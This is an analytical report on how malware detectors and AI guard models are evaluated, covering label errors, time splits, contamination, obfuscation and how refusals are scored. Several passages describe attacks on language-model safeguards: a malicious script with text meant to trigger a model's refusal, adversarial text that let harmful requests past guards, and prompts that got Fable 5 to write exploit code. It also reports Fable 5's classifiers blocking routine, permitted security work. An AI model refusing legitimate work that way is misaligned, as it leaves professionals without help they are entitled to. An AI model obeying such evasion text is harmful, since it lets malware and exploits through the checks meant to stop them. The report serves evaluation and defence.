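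Language models can provide labels too. MOLOT judges individual files, but public collections usually label only whole packages. Lopatkin and colleagues had experts label 394 files by hand and used two language models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, to label the rest. The two models found malicious activity in 97.6% and 99.2% of the files that the experts had marked as malicious, and wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of files from trusted projects.

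Those are good results, but the validation set has 1,269 malicious Python files with a usable sequence, and the experts labelled only 373 Python files in total. At least 896 labels must therefore have come from somewhere else, most likely from the language models, so MOLOT's file-level scores probably measure in part how closely its output matches those models' labels. A detector built on one of the same two models could have an unfair advantage, because it would tend to repeat the errors in the labels.

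### Checking the labels by hand

When a detector flags a sample labelled harmless, either the detector or the label is wrong. Hu and colleagues collected their harmless tools from public websites and could not be sure all of them were safe. Two of the researchers therefore inspected 200 tools chosen at random from those that at least one of six scanners had flagged, and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

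Finding no malicious tools in a sample of 200 means, by the rule of three, that up to about 1.5% of the flagged tools could still be malicious. That would barely change the false-positive rate of the six scanners combined, which flagged about 66% of the harmless repositories. It could matter for Cisco's MCP Scanner, which flagged only about seven of the 1,147 repositories. If two or three of those were malicious, its false-positive rate would fall by roughly a third. A random sample of 200 from the combined alerts would probably include few of the tools it flagged.

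AWS used a stricter procedure for the Deception Benchmark. Several reviewers examined each label without seeing each other's answers or the original reasoning. If further review didn't settle a disagreement, AWS moved the sample to the unscored part of the benchmark instead of correcting the label. AWS repeated this process until reviewers disputed fewer than 3% of the scored samples. People then checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

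Removing disputed samples makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes code that even careful reviewers find hard to judge. A deployed detector has to classify that code too.

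## Attacks newer than the test set, and attackers who adapt

A company buys a detector to catch future attacks, but every test set consists of attacks that someone has already collected. How well a test result predicts later performance depends partly on how the evaluators split the samples between training and testing.

Many evaluators split their samples into training and test sets at random. Malware comes in families of related programs, so a random split puts members of nearly every family in both sets, even after the evaluators remove exact copies. A classifier can then do well by recognising relatives of its training examples. In use, it also has to judge families that appeared after its training.

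*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters by testing two well-known classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% of the apps were malicious. The table shows the F1 scores for four ways of choosing the training and test apps.

| Training and test apps | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
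| Test on apps from the past | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Train on 2014, test on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row matches real use, where all the training data is older than the code being judged, and both classifiers did worst in that row. In the third row, a classifier can score well by learning to tell old apps from new ones. A classifier trained on the npm benchmark described earlier could learn the same shortcut, because that benchmark combines malware from more than a decade with the latest versions of harmless packages.

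A large share of malware in the test set can make the decline look small. When 90% of the training and test apps were malicious, switching from a random split to a time split lowered Drebin's F1 only from 0.98 to 0.94, and MaMaDroid's from 0.97 to 0.96. A program that flagged every app would score 0.95 on that test, so neither classifier was clearly better than such a program with the time split.

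### Recent tests with a time split

*MalGuard* reports a similar test for PyPI. The researchers trained several classifiers on packages from 2021 and 2022, then tested them on packages from those years, 2023 and 2024. XGBoost and random forest are standard machine-learning methods, and EA4MP is a detector built on a small language model. The test sets were balanced, so the false-positive rates below follow from the published precision and recall.

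| | 2021–22 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost: recall | 80.3% | 59.0% | 53.4% |
| XGBoost: false-positive rate | 11% | 9% | 12% |
| Random forest: recall | 82.0% | 59.3% | 52.1% |
| Random forest: false-positive rate | 2% | 7% | 20% |
| EA4MP: recall | 90.7% | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| EA4MP: false-positive rate | 5% | 19% | 26% |

All three missed more attacks as time passed, and two also raised far more false alarms. A company would notice the false alarms but might not find out about the missed attacks.

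In another experiment in the same paper, which used packages from all four years, XGBoost and the random forest both had a recall of about 98%. Time can't explain the whole gap between that figure and the 2024 results, because recall was only about 80% even on packages from the same two years as the training data. One likely reason is that the dataset for those two years had only 1,281 malicious packages, compared with 9,664 for all four.

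A yearly average can hide when the decline happens. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) trained a decision-tree classifier on Windows programs from September 2019 and earlier, then tested it on programs from each of the next 12 months. Recall averaged 93.6%, but the monthly results imply that the classifier missed about 5% of malware in the first month and about 17% in the last.

New families account for only a small part of that increase. In the last month, the classifier missed 27% of malware from families absent from its training data, but those families made up 15% of the month's malware. Its miss rate for familiar families rose from 3.6% to 15.3%, which accounts for about four fifths of the overall increase. A test that only holds out unfamiliar families would therefore not measure most of the increase.

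Malware can escape a classifier without becoming more sophisticated. Guo and colleagues ran the same versions of their npm detectors on malware from different years. The decision-tree version of SAP caught 87.15% of malicious packages from 2021 but only 39.49% of those from 2023. Over the same period, malicious packages became simpler. Their average number of calls to sensitive functions fell from 12.5 to 6.8, which made them look more like harmless packages. Recall for CEREBRO, another detector, fell from 76.61% on malware from 2022 to 27.04% on malware from 2024 and 2025.

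IntelGuard's recall stayed above 91% for every period from 2021 onwards. Guo and colleagues attribute this to its knowledge base of expert reports on earlier attacks, which they say does not become outdated as the appearance of code changes. But the knowledge base dates from 2025, so this wasn't a time split for IntelGuard. When it judged a package from 2022, it could retrieve reports written years later. A fair test would have limited it to reports published before each package.

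Engineers can slow the decline by retraining. Saul and colleagues retrained their decision tree every month, each time adding labels for 1% of the previous month's samples, and its average recall rose to 95.8%. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) warns that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. A published figure for a regularly updated product describes one version in one period.

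### Contamination in classifiers and frontier models

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test items or reports about them. A specialised classifier may have trained on the same public collections that evaluators use for testing. Lopatkin and colleagues took some of the malicious Python packages in MOLOT's training data from Datadog's public dataset, and *MalTotal* used a Datadog dataset to test its detector. Anyone comparing the two detectors on Datadog's packages would first have to remove the ones that MOLOT trained on. MOLOT's engineers could do this easily because they have a list of its training packages.

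For a frontier model, outsiders usually have no such list, and removing the packages themselves would not be enough, because the training data may also include incident reports that name a package, reproduce its code and explain why it is malicious. Such reports are common. The IntelGuard researchers collected 8,024 web pages from 22 security sources, and 4,420 of them contained substantive analysis of malicious code. A model trained on these pages could identify a well-known package from memory, which would tell an evaluator little about how it would judge an unknown one.

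IntelGuard can benefit from such reports through both its language model and its knowledge base. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* kept the test packages out of the knowledge base, but this doesn't remove them from the language model's training data.

The effect can be large in other coding tasks. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested how often GPT-4o wrote correct programs. The model's success rate was lower on tasks released after its training data ended than on older tasks. In Java, it solved 52.0% of the older tasks but only 32.8% of the newer ones, and in Scala its rate dropped by about 14 percentage points, to 21.6%. The rate stayed low and stable in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data. That pattern fits contamination better than a general rise in difficulty, although scores that are already low have less room to fall.

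### MalTotal's check on 260 newer packages

*MalTotal* (August 2026) looked for this effect in malware detection. Its main test set contains packages released before May 2024. For comparison, the researchers ran the detector on 260 randomly selected malicious packages released after January 2025, half in Python and half in JavaScript, using two language models available by that date.

| | Precision, older | Precision, newer | Recall, older | Recall, newer |
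|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 95.7% | 95.7% | 96.9% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, JavaScript | 93.3% | 89.2% | 88.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4o, Python | 98.6% | 95.3% | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o, JavaScript | 94.3% | 88.0% | 91.9% | 90.4% |

The paper concludes that contamination may give a slight advantage but doesn't undermine its results. The figures support that conclusion only roughly, because with 130 malicious packages per language, each recall figure for the newer packages has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Three of the four changes in recall are smaller than that, and one is an improvement. The test could detect a drop as large as GPT-4o's in Java, but it could not reliably detect a drop of three or four points.

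None of the four newer recall figures corresponds to a whole number of detections out of 130, so the researchers may have left some packages out of the count. The precision figures also depend on which harmless packages they used. If those packages were old, the model's training data could have included them.

If a package was released after a model's training cutoff, the training data could not have included the package or a report about it. The model could still have had access to either if the evaluators used an updated version of the model or let it search the web. A model trained in 2026 may have trained on reports about malware from early 2025, so evaluators need newer packages for each new model.

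A model may have trained on the same attack under another name even if the sample is dated after its training cutoff. For example, a package from the second wave of the Shai-Hulud campaign could be newer than the cutoff even though the training data covers the first wave. Comparing recall before and after the cutoff also can't separate the effect of memory from changes in the attacks. Recall may fall because the newer malware is harder to detect, or stay the same because easier malware makes up for the model no longer having seen the attacks in training.

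Saul and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by repeating the procedure on new malware. Their original samples were several years older than the training cutoff of Gemini 3 Pro, the model that wrote their detection rules. For the repeat, they collected 4,896 malicious programs from 2026. A newer Gemini version with the same cutoff wrote rules from 4,307 of these programs, and the researchers tested the rules on the other 589. Recall was 93.9%, compared with 94.2% on the old samples.

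This is good evidence that the rules did not depend on remembered malware. It is weaker evidence about future attacks, because the training and test programs both came from 2026. It provides no evidence about false alarms, because the researchers could not collect new harmless programs.

### MOLOT's transfer from Python to JavaScript

Code in another programming language is also new to a classifier. Lopatkin and colleagues trained one version of MOLOT only on Python and another only on JavaScript, then tested each on both languages. The Python version caught 91.5% of malicious Python packages but 33.1% of malicious JavaScript packages. The JavaScript version still caught 86.5% of malicious Python packages.

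Lopatkin and colleagues suggest that their JavaScript malware includes most of the behaviour found in their Python malware, plus behaviour that is rare in Python. Another reason may be that about 37% of the JavaScript training files were malicious, but only 8% of the Python ones. A classifier trained on data with little malware tends to give lower scores, so it flags fewer files at the same threshold.

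The errors fit this explanation. The Python version missed two thirds of the malicious JavaScript packages, but 93% of its alerts on JavaScript were correct, so a lower threshold might have recovered some of the lost recall. The JavaScript version flagged too much on Python, where only 46% of its file-level alerts were correct.

The version trained on both languages caught 96.9% of malicious JavaScript packages and 92.9% of malicious Python packages, so the method works for both. But a buyer can't assume that a figure for one language applies to one missing from the training data.

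### Attackers who respond to detectors

Time splits measure how well a detector works as attacks change, but attackers mostly made those changes for reasons unrelated to that detector. The splits can't show what would happen if attackers tried to evade it. Guo and colleagues found no evasion technique in 80.3% of the malicious npm packages. They attribute this to npm not scanning packages before publication, which means simple attacks still work. Recall on their benchmark therefore mostly reflects attackers who made no effort to hide. If npm began using one of these detectors to block packages, more attackers would have a reason to evade it.

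Obfuscation, which makes code harder to read without changing what it does, gives some idea of how far detection rates could fall. On the 541 packages with the most common form of obfuscation, CEREBRO and two versions of SAP each caught at most 26.6%. Packj caught 86.0%, but it also flags about 86% of harmless packages, so its high catch rate doesn't show that it is robust to obfuscation. Most of MOLOT's errors came from projects with obfuscated code, where it could not extract all the relevant calls.

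*Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* tested detectors on 1,041 malicious and 1,019 harmless Python packages that the researchers had obfuscated with the same tool. SAP's random-forest version was 65.8% accurate, down from 89.0% on ordinary packages. Among the prompted language models, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 52.8% because it labeled 85% of the malicious packages harmless, while GPT-4o flagged 62% of the harmless ones as malicious. IntelGuard's accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 96.5%.

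The researchers obfuscated both the malware and the ordinary packages, so obfuscation could not help a detector tell them apart in this test. In a registry where obfuscation is more common in malware, a detector that treats it as suspicious could do better than these results suggest.

### How to score a refusal

A language model can also fail by declining to answer. *GuardBreaker* (2026), an article on the security company ESET's news site, WeLiveSecurity, describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained text meant to trigger a language model's safety rules so that the model would refuse to analyse the rest of the file. The report is evidence that attackers now expect language models to scan their code, but it doesn't show whether the attempt worked or how often similar ones would.

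An evaluator can count a refusal as a miss, an alert or a missing answer. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 malicious files, passes 10 and refuses to judge 10. It also flags 3 of 100 harmless files, passes 95 and refuses to judge 2.

| Refusals count as | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Harmless" verdicts | 80% | 3% |
| Alerts | 90% | 5% |
| Missing answers, left out | 88.9% | 3.1% |

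A company has to either let the refused files through or hold them back, as with unfinished scans, so its results will match one of the first two rows, not the third.

How blocked answers were counted made little difference in a test by Saul and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro judged records of what 500 malicious and 500 harmless programs did when run. The provider's content filter blocked three of its answers, all about malware. Recall was 96.2% with the blocked answers counted as misses and 96.8% with them counted as alerts. Leaving them out would also give 96.8%.

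Three blocked answers in a test of ordinary malware are little evidence of how a model would handle files designed to cause refusals. Most unfinished scans are accidental, but an attacker may be able to cause refusals deliberately and so choose which files get no answer. If a company lets refused files through, its recall on malware that reliably causes refusals is zero, however high the published figure is. If it holds them for review, the text that triggered the refusal also exposes the attack.

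If a model refused 2% of harmless packages, as in the example, a scanner that covered all of npm and held every refused file would delay about 600 harmless releases a day. A company could reduce that number by sending refused files to a second detector that doesn't use a language model. In a cascade where the language model can overrule earlier alerts, a refusal should leave the alert in place.

An evaluator who knows how the deployed system handles refusals should score them the same way. Otherwise, the evaluator should report the number of refusals separately for malicious and harmless files, so that readers can calculate both results.

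## Guard models that judge requests for malicious code

A guard model that screens requests compares the conversation with a policy and returns a verdict, usually before any code has been written. The policy may be a fixed set of categories, or it may come from the operator.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compares 14 guards. Google's ShieldGemma has four harm categories, Meta's Llama Guard 14 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety 23, while IBM's Granite Guardian and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard accept custom ones. The guards also differ in the verdicts they can return. Alibaba's Qwen Guard can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", so an evaluator who needs a yes or no has to decide whether to count "controversial" as safe or unsafe.

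### The policy determines the correct verdict

Anthropic has published the policy for the classifiers that screen cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5, a frontier model released in June 2026. It has four classes:

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing, improving or debugging malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
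| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |

Anthropic acknowledges that high-risk requests are part of security professionals' daily work. It writes that legitimate requests differ from harmful ones in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A guard model with access only to the conversation can't verify either. When it blocks a licensed penetration tester, the verdict is correct under this policy, even though the tester has done nothing wrong.

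The correct verdict can also depend on the customer. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*, Claude Opus 5, a later model, blocks penetration testing by default, but customers in Anthropic's verification programme can get a less restricted version.

Suppose a test has 40 requests for malware, 20 for help with penetration testing and 40 for ordinary programming. Guard C flags the first two groups, and guard D flags only the malware.

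| | Policy forbids penetration testing | Policy allows penetration testing |
|---|---|---|
| Guard C | Recall 100%, false-positive rate 0%, F1 1.00 | Recall 100%, false-positive rate 33%, F1 0.80 |
| Guard D | Recall 67%, false-positive rate 0%, F1 0.80 | Recall 100%, false-positive rate 0%, F1 1.00 |

Each guard gets a perfect score under one policy and scores clearly worse than the other guard under the other policy, even though its verdicts are the same under both. A buyer therefore has to know how the benchmark labels security testing before comparing the scores.

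### What guards and benchmarks call the category

*CircleGuardBench* comes from White Circle, a company that sells guard models. Its "Cybercrime, Hacking, and Digital Exploits" category covers requests to generate malicious code, along with social engineering and password cracking. According to White Circle's comparison of rival guards, Llama Guard has a category for code abuse and prompt injection, but OpenAI's and Google's moderation services do not. A request for ransomware might still fall under a broader category, such as OpenAI's "illicit".

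SingGuard-NSFA, an open-source family of guards for AI agents, has a domain named "malicious code and cyberattack requests", according to Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA*. Anthropic's cyber classifiers have a narrower scope than White Circle's category. They exclude social engineering that involves no malware, though other classifiers may block some of it. On a benchmark that used White Circle's definition, Anthropic's cyber classifiers would miss such requests by design.

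A mismatch between a guard's policy and a benchmark's labels lowers measured recall, just as wrong labels do. Suppose a guard's policy covers 60% of the requests that a benchmark labels malicious, and the guard flags 95% of the covered requests and 2% of the rest. Its measured recall would be about 58%, which a reader could wrongly attribute to a weak model rather than a narrow policy.

Category names can mislead too. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from more than 150 policy documents and sorts them into eight domains, including "Code" and "Cyber". Code covers risks in the programs that language models write, such as insecure patterns and bias. Cyber covers malware, phishing and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 7.5% in Code and 69.8% in Cyber, so a buyer who used the Code figure to judge how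 well the model recognises requests for malware would badly underestimate it.

### A general safety score that leaves out malware

Harsh and colleagues tested their 14 guards on 79,331 samples, but none of the benchmark's eight categories is malicious code. They are violence, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. The researchers removed cybercrime because they consider it a security issue, not a safety issue. All the harmless samples come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text scored for toxicity, so the false-positive rates are also weak evidence of how often the guards would flag ordinary programming requests.

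The general ranking doesn't hold for cyber requests. On this benchmark, WildGuard, from the research institute Allen AI, has an F1 of 0.73 and Llama Guard 4 has 0.47. In the Cyber domain of GuardSet-X, Llama Guard 4 is slightly ahead, with 0.84 to WildGuard's 0.80. A company that used the general score to choose between them for cyber requests would wrongly expect WildGuard to do much better.

The benchmark's winner depends on how the evaluators treated one label. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen Guard's "controversial" verdicts as "unsafe", which put it first, with a recall of 84.0%. Counting them as "safe" would have put it tenth, with a recall of 46.8%. They consider the higher recall worth the extra false alarms. The published precision implies that their choice raises the false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts flagged as unsafe, from about 7% to 46%. Youden's J is therefore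 slightly lower than it would be if "controversial" counted as "safe" (0.38 against 0.40).

### GuardSet-X results for cyber requests

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards. For each rule, a language model wrote requests that broke it, then rewrote them into harmless requests on the same topic. The harmless half therefore consists largely of hard negatives, and the set is balanced. These are the results for seven of the guards:

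| Guard | Cyber: F1 | Cyber: recall | Code: F1 | Code: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge 2 | 0.891 | 90.1% | 0.565 | 45.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.880 | 86.2% | 0.510 | 36.0% |
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 0.877 | 89.5% | 0.640 | 50.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.835 | 75.9% | 0.390 | 29.0% |
| WildGuard | 0.802 | 86.2% | 0.550 | 50.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 0.518 | 53.3% | 0.500 | 52.0% |
| Azure Content Safety | 0.033 | 1.8% | 0.003 | 0.1% |

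The best guards caught about 90% of the harmful cyber requests. In Code, the highest F1 of any guard was 0.640, which is lower than the 0.667 that flagging every request would score. Azure's recall in Cyber was 1.8%, which is so low that Azure more likely lacks a category for these requests than has a weak model.

Newer versions aren't always better at this task. Llama Guard 2 missed 14% of the harmful cyber requests, while Llama Guard 4 missed 24%. Between those versions, F1 on social-media messages rose from 0.50 to 0.62. A company that upgraded to improve general moderation could therefore end up with a weaker filter for malware requests.

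The smallest Llama Guard 3 has an F1 between 0.46 and 0.52 in every domain, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing on a balanced set. Kang and colleagues point out that it averaged 0.485, compared with 0.423 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and conclude that larger guards aren't always better. This pair is weak evidence for that conclusion, because random guessing would also have scored higher than the larger version.

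These Cyber figures combine malware with phishing and other attacks. For malware, the better figures are the results for individual risk categories, which Kang and colleagues give in an appendix. A guard's F1 generally has a standard deviation of more than ten points across categories, so a guard that scores 0.89 on Cyber could do much worse on malware alone.

The F1 and recall figures don't reliably give a false-positive rate either. They normally would on a balanced set, but the smaller ShieldGemma's F1 of 0.268 and recall of 40% would imply about 158 false alarms per 100 harmless requests, which is impossible. The published scores may be averages over categories, in which case the usual calculation doesn't apply.

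Kang and colleagues also took harmful requests that the five leading guards had all flagged and added text designed to mislead the guards. On the Cyber requests, Granite Guardian (5B) let 91% through and WildGuard about 8%. Although WildGuard had the lower F1 on unaltered requests, a buyer who expects users to try to get around the filter might still prefer it.

### Ten guards on public and new prompts

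*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate, at 85.3%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on the 1,300 prompts from public datasets but 33.8% on the 145 new ones that Young wrote or commissioned for the test. Young suggests contamination as one possible cause, but adds that the new prompts may be different or harder.

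The new set also has a higher share of harmful prompts. By the paper's totals, 135 of the 145 new prompts are harmful, compared with 800 of the 1,300 public ones. A guard that allows nearly every prompt will therefore have lower accuracy on the new set even if its recall stays the same. This explains most of the reported fall in accuracy for Llama Guard 3 (8B), from 51.1% to 24.8%. Its recall works out at about 22% on the public prompts and between 19% and 27% on the new ones. Qwen3Guard's recall, however, fell from about 90% to between 29% and 36%.

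Neither figure measures accuracy on malware requests alone. The public prompts, from JailbreakBench, include a request for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. But the paper gives only the range of error rates across that dataset's categories, which is 8.9% to 27.8% for all ten guards combined. The new prompts are mostly requests with a business or research pretext, and many concern social engineering.

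Some of the labels on the new prompts depend heavily on which policy is applied. One example in the paper is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Under Anthropic's policy, questions about widely known security practices are benign. The paper's annotators agreed closely on the labels, but this shows only that they applied the same standard, and another operator might have chosen a different one.

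The guard model Nemotron-Safety-8B answered the request instead of classifying it in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Operators have to plan for such answers as they do for refusals.

### Benchmarks that publish only averages

*CircleGuardBench* includes requests for malicious code, but White Circle's announcement has no separate results for them. The benchmark ranks guards by a single score that multiplies several F1 figures and lowers the result for errors and slow responses. A perfectly accurate guard that is too slow can score at most 0.7. If the score multiplied three F1 figures, a fast guard with 0.9 on each would get 0.73 and rank above the slow, perfectly accurate one. That may suit a chat service that has to answer at once, but readers can't work out a guard's recall on malware requests from the ranking. White Circle reports that its own two models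 top the ranking.

SingGuard-NSFA's developers report an F1 above 94% for all four of their models on three multilingual test sets. Malicious code is one of five domains of risky requests, but Help Net Security gives only the averages. If the five domains counted equally, a guard with an F1 of 98% in four of them and 80% on malicious code would still average 94.4%.

The developers also trained small add-on classifiers for their own risk categories and attached them to Llama Guard 3, which raised its F1 on their multilingual request benchmark by 17.6 points. Part of Llama Guard's original deficit may therefore have come from categories or languages that its training had not covered. A comparison based on one developer's risk categories favours the guard trained on them.

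### False alarms on code reviews

Programming requests can look suspicious to a guard model because they contain commands and code fragments. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, tested three unnamed cloud platforms. The researchers set every filter to its strictest level and finished the tests before 10 March 2025.

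| Blocked by the input filter | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Code reviews among them | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Maths questions among them | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Harmful prompts, of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |

Unit 42 concludes that the filters commonly misclassified code reviews. All seven false positives on the first two platforms were requests for code review, including some with entirely harmless code. Calculating the false-positive rate for code reviews, however, also requires the number of them in the test. If each of the four harmless datasets supplied 250 prompts, Platform 2 blocked 2.4% of the code reviews, and Platform 3 blocked 10% of them and 38% of the maths questions. On that assumption, code was a particular weakness of Platform 2, while Platform 3 was too strict in general.

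Platform 3 stopped only two more harmful prompts than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms, about 60 for each extra detection. That would be worthwhile only if a miss did more than about 60 times as much harm as a false alarm, and that multiple would have to be far higher in live traffic with few harmful requests. The harmful prompts covered topics from keyloggers to hate speech, so none of the three detection rates is specific to malicious code.

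### Anthropic's cyber classifiers on Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. When its classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Security professionals soon complained. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force team said Fable rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the system had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

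Anthropic's policy classifies incident response and general reading about security as benign, so these blocks were false alarms under that policy. Blocking a penetration test would not count as a false alarm. The complaints show that false alarms happened, but not how often.

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards were conservative and triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*. That figure doesn't measure how often the safeguards block legitimate security work, because it includes correct blocks and is a share of all users' sessions. If security professionals accounted for 2% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every one of their sessions and the overall rate could still be below 5%. Anthropic's system card for the model reports very low refusal rates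 for harmless prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias, but those rates don't cover cyber requests.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this zone the "safety margin", and made it much larger than for earlier models. The margin makes the classifiers less likely to miss a harmful request, and it means that a user who gets slightly past them often reaches only harmless requests. Anthropic knew that the false alarms would frustrate users, but accepted them in order to make the model's other capabilities widely available. Sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8 makes each false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer, though from a less capable model.

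A dispute over one set of prompts widened the margin further. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and wrote that the prompts were designed for defensive work, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Anthropic agreed that the work was routine defence, but trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It warned that the classifier would also flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

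Blocking those prompts probably had little security benefit. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. One of them was Opus 4.8, the model that answers blocked requests.

Anthropic later loosened the restrictions. Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model* reports that when Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it expected the classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The cyber restrictions were still stronger than those on Opus 4.8, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes Opus 5 as weaker at cybersecurity tasks than Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. A missed request would therefore probably do less harm, which makes a higher threshold easier to justify. In September, Anthropic released new models and safeguards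 that could reduce cybersecurity interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

Fewer interventions can mean fewer false alarms, more missed attacks or both. If requests and policy stayed the same, an 85% cut could come entirely from eliminating false alarms only if at least 85% of the earlier interventions were false alarms. Anthropic hasn't published the share that were. Part of the reduction also comes from a difference in policy, because Anthropic allows Opus 5 to search source code for vulnerabilities, including some searches that Fable 5's classifiers would block.

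## Comparing specialised classifiers with general frontier models

Vendors and researchers often support a specialised classifier with a table in which it outscores several general frontier models. They argue that the classifier is the better detector because it scored highest on the same items.

A higher accuracy figure shows that a specialised classifier is better than a general model, or the reverse, only if the comparison was otherwise equal. Both detectors need the same definition of what to flag, the same information about each item and comparable thresholds. The general model should be a current version, with as much work put into its prompts as went into training the classifier, and with similar tools and time to reason. Neither detector should have been trained on the test items.

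There is no common standard for evaluating guard models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a test run in partnership with NVIDIA. Evaluators therefore have to decide most of the method themselves. In this test, Artificial Analysis wrote the prompts that turned two general models into safety classifiers, so those models' scores depend partly on the quality of the prompts.

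### SuperIntel's model for vulnerable code

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra et al., 2026) compares one specialised model with six general ones at finding vulnerable code, not malicious code. The specialised model, Defense-LLM, performed best. The researchers work for SuperIntel, which built Defense-LLM by further training an open-source model with 80 billion parameters. The test set, from other researchers, has 150 functions in C, Java and Python from the public benchmark VulnLLM-R, and 78 of them are vulnerable.

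| Model | Recall | False-positive rate | Published F1 | Usual F1 | Correct, of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-LLM | 84.6% | 9.7% | 0.873 | 0.874 | 131 |
| Codex 5.3 | 82.1% | 15.3% | 0.833 | 0.837 | 125 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | 27.8% | 0.811 | 0.833 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.0% | 36.1% | 0.774 | 0.811 | 117 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 43.1% | 0.742 | 0.796 | 113 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.7% | 45.8% | 0.714 | 0.773 | 109 |
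| GPT-5.4 | 74.4% | 33.3% | 0.705 | 0.725 | 106 |

The published F1 averages two scores, one for finding vulnerable functions and one for finding safe ones. The "usual F1" column, calculated from the paper's counts, covers only the vulnerable functions, like F1 scores elsewhere in this field. Defense-LLM leads on both, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost level with Codex 5.3 on the usual F1, because the averaged version penalises models that flag a lot of safe code.

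Defense-LLM got six more functions right than Codex 5.3. This lead would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if Codex had also failed on all 19 functions that Defense-LLM got wrong. That is unlikely for two such different models, so the test doesn't reliably show which is better.

SuperIntel trained Defense-LLM to answer "benign" when it is unsure. All the models got the same prompts, but they can still have different thresholds for calling code malicious. Part of the gap in the table could therefore come from a difference in thresholds, which a user can change with a few sentences, as AWS did with its proof-of-exploit prompt.

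A difference in caution can't explain Defense-LLM's lead over Codex 5.3, which found two fewer vulnerable functions and raised four more false alarms. It may explain more of the lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found four more vulnerable functions than Defense-LLM but raised 13 more false alarms. With this mix of functions, Gemini would be the better choice for a company that considers a miss more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

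A model gets credit for finding a vulnerable function only if it also names the exact entry in MITRE's catalogue of flaws. All the models sometimes confused neighbouring entries, such as weak encryption and hard-coded passwords. A reviewer given the right function with the wrong label would still find the flaw, so recall in practice could be higher than in the table.

GPT-5.4 came last, but it was the only general model the researchers ran without reasoning. They tried to add Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos, but the provider's safeguards blocked the requests. The comparison therefore covers general models available in spring 2026, but not the strongest ones.

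Either side could have benefited from contaminated training data. Anyone can download the test functions, so a general model may have trained on them. SuperIntel trained its own models partly on material based on public vulnerability records, which could describe some of the same flaws.

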